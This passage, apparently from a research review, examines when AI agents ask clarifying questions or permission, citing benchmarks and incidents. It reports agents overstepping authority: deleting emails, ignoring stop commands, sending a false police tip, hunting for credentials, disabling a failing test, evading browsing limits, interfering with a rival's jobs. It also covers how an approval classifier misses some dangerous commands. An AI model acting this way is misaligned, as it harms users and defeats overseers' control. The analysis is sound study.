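Shaikh and colleagues tested the effect of training on these labels by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on sample conversations and then training it with DPO on UltraFeedback. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage, and each version wrote the supporter's messages in 100 emotional-support conversations between people. GPT-4 then marked whether each message was a clarifying question, a follow-up question (one that asks for more detail when nothing has been misunderstood) or an acknowledgement such as "I see".

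The researchers compared these marks with what the human supporter had done at the same point, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the model and the human agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Agreement showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but declined during DPO. The correlation between the number of DPO steps and kappa averaged −0.79 across the three kinds of message and was −0.78 for clarifying questions. These correlations show a steady decline but don't measure its size. The paper's figures for the two stages show how often the models asked and how well they matched the human supporters. The kappas in the first column measure agreement between two humans.

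| | Humans | Mistral after supervised fine-tuning | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions, share of messages | 3.05% | 0.47% | 0.93% |
| Follow-up questions, share of messages | 27.87% | 20.03% | 15.99% |
| Kappa for clarifying questions | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Kappa for follow-up questions | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

After DPO, the model asked fewer follow-up questions, but its rate of clarifying questions roughly doubled. Both clarifying rates are so close to zero that the difference may be chance. Kappa for clarifying questions fell from 0.12 to 0.10, a change far smaller than its margin of error. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers started DPO from the fine-tuned version that agreed best with humans. The experiment is therefore better evidence that DPO reduced follow-up questions than that it reduced clarifying ones.

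Models trained on human feedback, rather than labels from an AI judge, showed losses too. In a set of Llama 7B models, the three kinds of message became 7.0% less frequent on average after PPO and 12.1% less frequent after DPO. Average agreement with humans fell by about 40% in both cases. These averages include acknowledgements, so they don't isolate questions either.

Telling a model to ask more questions helped only partly. With such instructions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of messages, up from 11% and about one and a half times the human rate. Its agreement with humans on follow-ups rose from 0.12 to 0.26, but its agreement on clarifying questions fell slightly below chance, so it was asking them at the wrong moments.

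### How often assistants should ask

A low rate of questions isn't a fault in itself, because most requests are clear enough to answer. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2% of theirs. In a comparison dataset, people playing the assistant also asked for clarification in 2% of turns.

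The rate at which users had to correct misunderstandings is a clearer sign of trouble. They did so in 18% of their turns with the AI assistants and 3% of their turns with the human ones. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since the human assistants were handling requests in a staged exercise.

Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests. Seven models, the newest from early 2025, responded appropriately to 96% of the requests that needed no question but only 2% of those that did. The 2% figure probably understates how well the models did, because the researchers decided which requests needed a question by training a model to predict how the user would continue, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labelled as needing a question, though a list of common causes would answer it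 well. Other requests, such as a block of code with no instructions, clearly do need one.

The same paper mentions a possible cause unrelated to preference labels. Earlier research found that models tend to follow instructions even without training to do so, perhaps because their pretraining text contains many instructional articles. Preference training may then strengthen this existing tendency.

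### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to delay the label. Their method starts with a question that several people have answered differently, such as one about "football" that could mean either of two sports. Each answer stands for a user who wanted that answer. If the model asks a clarifying question, a simulated version of each user replies to it, and the model then gives each of them a final answer. The clarifying question $q$ earns the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted:

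$$\mathrm{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{EM}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of users, $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ wanted, and $\hat y_i$ is the answer they got. $\mathrm{EM}$ is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise. A direct answer is scored the same way, except that every user receives the same answer.

In the payment example, suppose two of four users mean one supplier and two mean the other. A correct statement about one supplier answers two users and scores 0.5. Asking "Which supplier?" scores 1 if the model then answers all four correctly, so the method favours the question. If all four users mean the same supplier, both replies score 1, and the method favours the direct answer to discourage needless questions. The question also gains nothing if the model can't find the answer after the user replies.

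Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models with 1,960 questions from real Google searches, using GPT-4 to play the users. The table shows F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the users' answers that it found. For models that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question, the figures in brackets show how often they asked.

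| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO on single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO on later outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Can choose, supervised fine-tuning | 21.3 (12%) | 28.2 (40%) | 20.3 (43%) |
| Can choose, DPO on later outcomes | 24.3 (56%) | 29.1 (57%) | 24.6 (61%) |

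The two DPO versions that always ask learned from the same candidate questions and differed only in how the researchers ranked them. The single-turn ranking came from a reward model trained on ordinary preference data, and only one of the three models improved much with it. Ranking by later outcomes raised F1 by a further four to six points. Every candidate was a question, so this comparison shows that single-turn labels are poor at picking which question to ask, but it doesn't test whether they discourage asking.

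The models that could choose whether to ask a question asked more often after DPO on labels based on later outcomes, so preference training can encourage questions if the labels reward them. However, the experiment included no matching models trained on single-turn labels, so it doesn't show that ordinary labels would have made these models ask less.

The models also learned less about when to ask than the higher scores suggest. The Llama 2 version's decisions about when to ask matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a random policy that asked equally often. It was better at recognising when its direct answer to a clear question would be right (61.9% against 55.4%).

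Asking helped even on questions with only one right answer, where there was nothing to clarify. Llama 2's F1 on these questions was 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it had been trained with DPO on later outcomes and always asked a clarifying question. However, GPT-4 played the user and knew the right answer. The researchers removed replies that stated it outright, but other replies may have raised the score by giving hints that no real user could give.

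The tie-breaking rule penalises an extra turn only when two replies are otherwise equal. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of when models ask questions, subtracts a penalty for them from the score in every conversation. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, usually worked out what the user wanted but took so many turns that its score was strongly negative. GPT-4.1, an older model without special training in reasoning, came close to the best possible score. Asking too many questions is therefore also a failure, and a training method that simply rewarded questions could cause it.

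### Agents that have to notice what is missing

Ambiguity in a request to a chatbot is visible from the start, but an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs information only a person has. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for that information. They took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries, and hid or garbled three to five essential details in each. For example, one query has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing in the database defines "quick".

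The agent can use a tool to ask a simulated colleague questions. An AI judge compares each question with a list of the missing details. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns that detail. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without the missing details and that at least one model usually solved with them.

They score the agent's questions with Ask-F1:

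$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{missing details obtained}}{\text{all missing details}}$$

$P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. An agent that asks 50 questions to obtain four of five missing details has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that obtains one detail with a single question and guesses the other four has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, so its Ask-F1 is 33%.

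The next table gives the results from April 2026. An agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three tries.

| Model and type of task | Passed with all details given | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
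| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The fall in the pass rate overstates how poorly the agents asked questions, because one wrong guess is enough to fail a task. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61.2% of the missing details on SQL tasks. If a task has four such details and the agent has an independent 61.2% chance of obtaining each one, it obtains all four in about 14% of tries. It then has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three tries, which is close to the 39.3% it achieved. The two GPT models asked too few questions on SQL tasks, between one and two for roughly four gaps.

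Trinh and colleagues used an AI judge to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong beliefs, such as the wrong definition of a term. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. It did this in 45% of its SQL runs classified as "alignment" failures, which involve pursuing the wrong goal or making things up, but that is only 9 of 20 runs. The agent had no way to ask questions in those runs, yet the figure was still 8 of 20 when it had a tool for asking. Noticing a gap and asking about it therefore seem to be partly separate skills. The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* similarly expressed doubt and then gave a definite answer.

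Newer models have narrowed the gap considerably. On the current leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder scores 79.67%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.33% and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33%. These appear to be pass rates across both types of task. Opus 4.6 scored only 24% on that measure in the April paper, so the evaluation has probably changed too. Even so, the best models on the current leaderboard score about twice as high as Opus 4.6, so any claim that agents can't tell when to ask is out of date.

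### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions, using reinforcement learning without preference labels. The agent earned 0.3 points for each question about a missing detail and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it received a bonus equal to the share of missing details it had asked about.

The model asked better questions on tasks it had not seen. *HiL-Bench*, a short article on the same research (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that pass rates rose too. A model trained only on SQL also asked better questions on software tasks, so it had learned more than which details SQL tasks tend to lack.

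The reward was generous to questions, however. In a task with four missing details, asking about a new one earns 0.3 points at once and adds 0.25 to the final bonus. If $p$ is the chance that a question hits such a detail, asking pays when

$$0.55\,p > 0.1\,(1-p)$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above about 15%. The agent can therefore waste five questions for every useful one and still come out ahead. Precision improved anyway, but every task in the benchmark has something missing, and each test used only 30 tasks. The results can't show whether the trained agent would pester a user whose instructions were already complete.

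### The same model under different instructions

Developers can discourage an agent from asking questions without any training, through its instructions and the software around it. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products. Some products let the agent ask questions while planning but strongly discouraged or prevented it from asking once it had started writing code.

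With its default settings, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 7% of tasks and asked an average of 0.5 questions. When the researchers gave it a separate tool for asking questions and told it that it had to ask or it would fail, its pass rate rose to 53% and its average to 4.7 questions. Anthropic's Claude Code improved only from 3% to 15%, even with the instructions that suited it best. It responded better to a rule against inferring missing details from the existing code than to a general order to ask.

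The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so Codex's lack of questions was due in large part to its setup. The difference between the two products suggests that training also matters, because it affects how readily a model follows such an order.

Agents also do fairly well when asking is a separate stage of the job. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 software projects from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent, explicitly told to clarify critical details, first questions a simulated client and then writes the software with no further help. In a separate run that also starts after the questioning, it answers about five questions on what the client wants, and these answers determine its clarification score.

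GPT-6 Astra had the highest clarification score, 87.5%, and the lowest of the nine models scored 71.8%. These scores measure how well the agent understood the job, and some of that understanding came from the files and the original request. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, would have scored about 41% without talking to the client at all. The effect on finished software was larger:

| Model | Projects passed without asking | After questioning the client | With full requirements given |
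|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking clarifying questions recovered more than half of the performance lost to missing requirements. The remaining gap suggests that the agents stopped asking too early, asked about the wrong things or misunderstood some replies.

How well a model asks for clarification may depend a lot on the setting. On SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Sol had a clarification score of 78.1% and passed 57% of the projects, but it scores only 32.33% on the HiL-Bench leaderboard. HiL-Bench also tells agents to ask when they can't find something, so permission alone doesn't explain the difference. There, an agent has to notice that information is missing while it works on the task, then interrupt its work to ask, whereas in SWE-Clar its only job at first is to find out what the client wants. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the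 comparison only suggests that an agent's disposition to ask matters as well as its ability to write a good question.

### When only a person can help

An agent may know what is wrong and still not ask for help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents bugs to fix and then broke something in their working environment. In one example, the agent had to edit files that only an administrator could change. By its fifth step, it had seen the edit fail, checked who owned the files and failed to change the permissions. It should then have asked for access, but it kept retrying, tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test, stopping only when it ran out of steps.

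The benchmark covers 12 kinds of fault and eight models across 19,371 runs. For each fault that only a person could fix, the researchers defined what evidence an agent would need to see to know that it was stuck. The agents saw this evidence in 98.6% of runs with such faults, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. The agents could have ended the task earlier and reported that they had not verified a fix.

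When the researchers added a tool for handing the task to a person, along with instructions for using it, only 6.7% of runs reached the limit. The share of runs in which the agent took a clearly unsafe step after it had seen enough, such as guessing a password, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Here, a legitimate way to stop also made some forbidden shortcuts less common, though this is a separate matter from whether an agent seeks permission before a risky action.

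The tool's effect depended on the model. Kimi K2.5 used up all its steps far less often with the tool than without it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra had never reached the step limit, even without the tool. The smaller Qwen3-Coder model used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. For that model, Chen and colleagues added a program that detected when the evidence was sufficient and reminded the agent to reconsider. This raised the handover rate from 16.3% to 42.5% on a separate set of tasks.

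Agents also made the opposite mistake, though it was a small problem. In ten runs with a temporary fault, an agent handed over the task when another attempt would have worked.

Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training models to complete tasks, which can include reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing tests. This is plausible, because an agent gets no reward for asking questions in a training environment where no one can answer, whatever human judges prefer. But they didn't vary the training, so their study tests neither this explanation nor one based on preference labels.

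None of these agent benchmarks isolates preference data as the cause, because the finished models they compare also differ in pretraining, rewards and instructions. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on single-turn labels and the other on labels that take later turns into account. Both would then do tasks like those in HiL-Bench, with the same tools and instructions. Zhang and colleagues' method could supply the second set of labels, but they have tried it only on short factual questions with simulated users.

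## Acting without permission

An agent can know exactly what it is about to do and still lack permission to do it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of test runs, and that extra reasoning made almost no difference. Preference labels that mainly reward helpfulness could encourage this, because a judge sees the interruption when an agent asks for permission, but rarely sees the loss that asking prevents. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, and in real incidents a lost instruction or excessive access can matter as much as training.

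### Missing information and missing authority

HiL-Bench tests whether agents ask for missing information, but an agent can also lack authority, which more research can't supply. In the payment example, suppose an agent finds out which of two suppliers the user means, checks the bank account and confirms that the March payment failed. It now has all the facts, but it has no authority to send the money again because the user asked only whether the payment had arrived.

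An agent can also overstep without doing any damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a user, Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages. The deleted emails were all promotions, so Emily has lost nothing important, but she had meant to decide for herself what to archive or delete.

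Access controls rarely mark this boundary. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) uses $P$ for the actions that the software allows and $D$ for the actions that the agent's instructions assign to it. An agent oversteps when it changes something through an action in $P$ but not in $D$. The same gap exists in human workplaces, where an engineer may have the access needed to restart another team's service, but colleagues would still treat an unrequested restart as an incident.

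Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes between dangerous actions that Claude Code takes out of overeagerness and those it takes by honest mistake. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes initiative the user would not approve, such as using a password it happened to find. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.

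Overconfidence about facts explains honest mistakes better than it explains overeager actions. But an agent can also be overconfident about what it is authorised to do. Kanchi quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests because they acted "under the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope".

### When asking is worth the interruption

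A simple rule for when an agent should ask compares two costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is wrong, $C$ the cost of the mistake, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask when

$$p \times C > c$$

Suppose the chance of error is 5% and an interruption costs the user 2 minutes:

| Cost of the mistake | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice | Error chance at which asking breaks even |
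|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes | Act | 20% |
| 1,000 minutes | 50 minutes | 2 minutes | Ask | 0.2% |

As with penalties for wrong answers on a test, no single level of confidence is enough to justify acting.

The rule also shows when overconfidence does harm. If the agent thinks its chance of error is 1% when it is really 5%, it wrongly acts without asking only when a mistake would waste between 40 and 200 minutes. Below 40 minutes, acting is right anyway, and above 200, even a 1% chance of error justifies asking. To act without asking when a mistake would waste 1,000 minutes, an agent must either believe that its chance of error is below 0.2% or ignore the lost time. The second is a real possibility, judging by the quiz models that kept answering as the penalty for errors rose.

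The rule assumes that the user answers correctly and that the agent has no easier way to reduce the risk. But the agent can often look up a fact itself, or make a backup so that a mistake does less damage.

When an agent decides whether to act or ask first, its chance of being wrong has to include the chance that the user would not agree, which can be high even when the facts are certain. A user who has told the agent to wait for approval has already decided that asking is worth the interruption, so the agent shouldn't overrule that decision with its own calculation.

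### What a helpfulness label leaves out

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs of responses, each pair to a different request to tidy up some files. In each pair, one agent deletes the files at once and the other asks first. As before, a deletion has a 5% chance of being a mistake that wastes 1,000 minutes, and a question takes 2 minutes. Over the 100 requests, always asking would take 200 minutes, while always deleting would waste about 5,000.

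As with clarifying questions, a judge who sees only the two responses is likely to prefer the finished work. Even a judge who knows how every deletion turned out would prefer the agent that acted in the 95 cases where nothing went wrong. Since the labels don't record how much was at stake, a reward model would learn odds of 19 to 1 in favour of acting. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, acting would score about 2.9 points higher, even though the user loses 25 times as much under that policy.

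However, a judge who assesses each decision by what the agent knew at the time would prefer the response that asks first in all 100 pairs, as would a judge instructed to mark down any unapproved deletion. Agents therefore learn from preference labels to act without permission only if judges reward the immediate result, or the outcome of each case taken separately.

The argument also depends on whether people overlook the harm from missing questions. Users' complaints offer a partial test.

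### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used the posts to build MANDATE, a list of 23 ways agents fail the people who delegate work to them. An AI classifier then found 6,623 reports of such failures in 4,367 posts.

Of these, 276 described an agent that took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, 3.4 times as many as the 81 that described an agent that asked when it should have gone ahead. Another 498 reports concerned agents that did work outside the task, and 88 concerned agents that bypassed a security control.

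The ratio doesn't measure how often either fault occurs. People choose what to post, and a deleted database is more interesting to write about than an unnecessary question. Most of the communities focus on coding or on running models at home. The researchers also excluded general complaints such as "the agent is annoying", which may have removed some mild complaints about questions. In validation, the classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

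Mittal and colleagues intended the posts to show what kinds of failure exist, not how common they are. In their follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, the number of participants who had encountered a failure had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often it appeared on Reddit.

The survey is more useful for testing the argument about labels. Between 14 and 17 participants read a short scenario describing each failure. They gave needless asking an average severity of 1.93 out of 5, one of the lowest scores. They considered acting without asking more serious than average but harder to notice.

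This partly supports the argument. If users expect to miss the failure, judges who see only a response or a brief report are likely to miss it too. But when a scenario described what had happened, participants cared more about an agent failing to ask a necessary question than about one asking a needless question. This suggests that better-informed judges would penalise the agent that failed to ask. However, the survey covered judgements about written scenarios, and none of those judgements became training data.

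### How often agents overstep

Complaints have no denominator, whereas a benchmark can count every run. Zhang, Li and colleagues built theirs, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They turned each case into an authorization contract with three parts:

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$$

Each case has a user's instruction, a list of results that count as completing the task, and a list of actions that the user has not authorised. In one case, the user asks an agent to diagnose an error in some code and consult a forum. Reading the forum is part of the task, but posting there from the user's account is on the list of unauthorised actions. An agent that posts sensitive code there and then reports the correct fix has completed the task but has also taken an unauthorised action.

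The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the source of temptation. The software never blocks the forbidden action, and there is always an authorised way to finish the job. Agents can contact a simulated user, who answers questions and refuses any forbidden proposal but doesn't volunteer what is forbidden. Four models, each run at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, produced 6,864 trajectories. An AI judge decided whether each trajectory included a forbidden action, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with the judge on 97.

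| Runs compared | Share in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Matched tasks where overstepping does or doesn't cause direct harm | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Matched tasks with a malicious instruction or an ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent did or didn't consult the user before finishing | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Across combinations of model, framework and effort, the rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its permissions. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks and also had the three highest rates of overstepping while completing them.

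More reasoning changed the rate for individual combinations by up to about six points in either direction, but none of these changes was statistically significant. If agents overstepped mainly because they had not thought hard enough, more reasoning should have helped. Sometimes more reasoning gave agents more time to explore, as when a user asked for a quarterly target and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort searched outside its workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

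The result for harm is more relevant to the act-or-ask rule, because a harmful action has a higher $C$ and an agent that followed the rule would take more care with it. The agents overstepped slightly less when the action was harmful, but the overall difference could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a clear difference, overstepping 17.9% of the time when the action was harmful and 24.4% when it was not.

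Agents overstepped more in response to ordinary pressures than to planted malicious instructions. These pressures included vague requests, outdated instructions, and forbidden shortcuts that took fewer steps than the permitted route. Developers have put much effort into defending agents against malicious instructions, but an agent that has learned to resist an attacker may still take a convenient shortcut.

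The benchmark's rates are better for comparing agents and conditions than for predicting what will happen to a typical user. Every task puts pressure on the agent to cross a particular line, and most everyday requests don't, so Zhang, Li and colleagues go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. The benchmark could also miss some overstepping, because the judge checks only for the actions listed in each contract.

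### Why the agents that asked did better

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and they overstepped less often in those runs. The agents chose when to ask, so this difference doesn't show that asking prevented overstepping. A generally careful model may both ask more and overstep less. Some tasks may also make the boundary easier to see, which would make agents more likely to ask and less likely to take the forbidden action.

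After the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task, consultation was still associated with 40% lower odds of overstepping. But tasks of the same type differ in the pressure they apply, and the adjustment doesn't account for those differences.

The count also includes questions that the agent asked before finishing the task but after doing something forbidden. Those questions could not have prevented the forbidden action, so counting them could hide part of a real benefit of asking.

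If asking does help, it may help less in practice than in the benchmark, where the simulated user replies at once, never tires and refuses every forbidden proposal. Zhang, Li and colleagues say that studies with real users are needed before anyone treats the association as a causal benefit. An experiment could randomly require some agents to ask before certain actions, then compare results on the same tasks.

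Even the agents that asked questions overstepped in 14.0% of runs. Asking about file formats, for example, doesn't establish whether the agent may post on a forum.

The models also differed widely in how often they consulted the user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%. Both were presumably trained with some kind of preference data, so such training can't suppress asking equally in every model. The comparison doesn't show whether the preference labels, other rewards or instructions account for the gap.

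### Three sets of incidents

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent had followed this routine on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it began deleting emails without waiting for her approval. Yue described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (Fortune, 2026).

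According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to make room for more, and her instruction was lost in the process. The best explanation for why the deletions started is therefore that the surrounding software lost her instruction. Software that kept the rule outside the conversation, or that withheld the power to delete until Yue approved, would have prevented the deletions however the model was trained.

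The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent carried on despite repeated commands to stop, and that Yue had to shut it down from the computer that hosted it. The earlier compaction can't explain why it carried on, because those commands came after the deletions had begun. The software may not have delivered them in time, or the model may have ignored them. Training could also have affected what the agent did after it lost the instruction, since an agent without a rule about deletion could still stop and ask. Yue had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but she thought she might have missed one.

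The false police tip that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 has a different explanation. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect.

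The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

The model's excessive access best explains how the tip reached the police. The test let the model make up tasks on live websites, and its instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but not forms in general. Even with that access, a more cautious model might not have invented a witness account and sent it to a real police force. The model failed to recognise the limits of a loosely worded task, but it doesn't seem to have lost any of its instructions.

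Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases that point more strongly to the models' own tendencies. Claude models got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in their own browsing tool. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports another case, in which an agent submitted a federal form after being told not to. Unless the software had dropped that instruction, training is the most likely explanation. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

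The third set comes from Anthropic's internal log of Claude Code's mistakes. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. It picked out the branches on a shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. The vague request contributed to the deletion, but the search for credentials had no similar excuse. Anthropic attributes the mistakes in the log to overeagerness.

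Even where training is the best explanation, the cause may not be preference training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the earlier break-ins during security tests to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Rewards for completing tasks could also produce that willingness.

### Questions, approvals and fatigue

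Some agents do ask for clarification in ordinary use. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code paused to ask for it more often than people interrupted the agent, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports. Claude Code most often paused to offer a choice of approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information (21%) or clarify a vague request (13%), according to a summary by the software company Darwin AI.

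These are mostly requests for information or preferences. They provide little evidence of whether the model would seek permission on its own, because Claude Code's default settings, as Anthropic notes, already required users to approve each action.

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's post on building auto mode reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but a plan also offers more to disagree with than a single command.

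A controlled study gives better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading approval prompts because they see so many. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

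The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so they may have been less careful. But the act-or-ask rule has to allow for users who miss things. If $q$ is the chance that the user catches a mistake when asked, asking is worthwhile only when

$$p \times C \times q > c$$

In the example with a 5% chance of a 1,000-minute mistake, asking a perfectly attentive user takes 2 minutes and saves 50 on average. If the user catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the average saving falls to 6.8 minutes, and at 5% it falls to 2.5. Asking too many questions therefore makes the important ones less effective, and an agent that asked about everything would not be much safer than one that asked about very little.

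Such numbers led Anthropic to replace most prompts with automatic review. In auto mode, a separate AI model called the classifier examines risky commands and blocks those it judges dangerous or beyond what the user wanted. Claude then tries a safer approach or asks the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that 11% still got through. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar reviewer, says that only about 7% of chats using that reviewer lead to an interruption.

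Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose which mode to use, so differences between users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

In an earlier test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the classifier let through 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the risk but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

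Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. How often users see permission requests now depends partly on this default, so it isn't a simple measure of how preference training affected the model.

### Restraint in newer models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the same overeager behaviour as the incident log. In its February 2026 sabotage report, Anthropic also found that the model had, without permission, sent emails and taken risky steps in coding tasks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

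Some newer models do better on at least one kind of overstepping. In one of Kanchi's simulations, two copies of a model each prepare a software release on shared machines. Each agent's written assignment covers only its own release, but the software also lets it cancel the other's jobs. In the competitive version, an agent's reward depends on doing better than its rival. Kanchi varied whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other release, and whether it stated what the agent would gain. These are the numbers of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered under competition:

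| Model | Interference not listed | Listed | Listed with the gain stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
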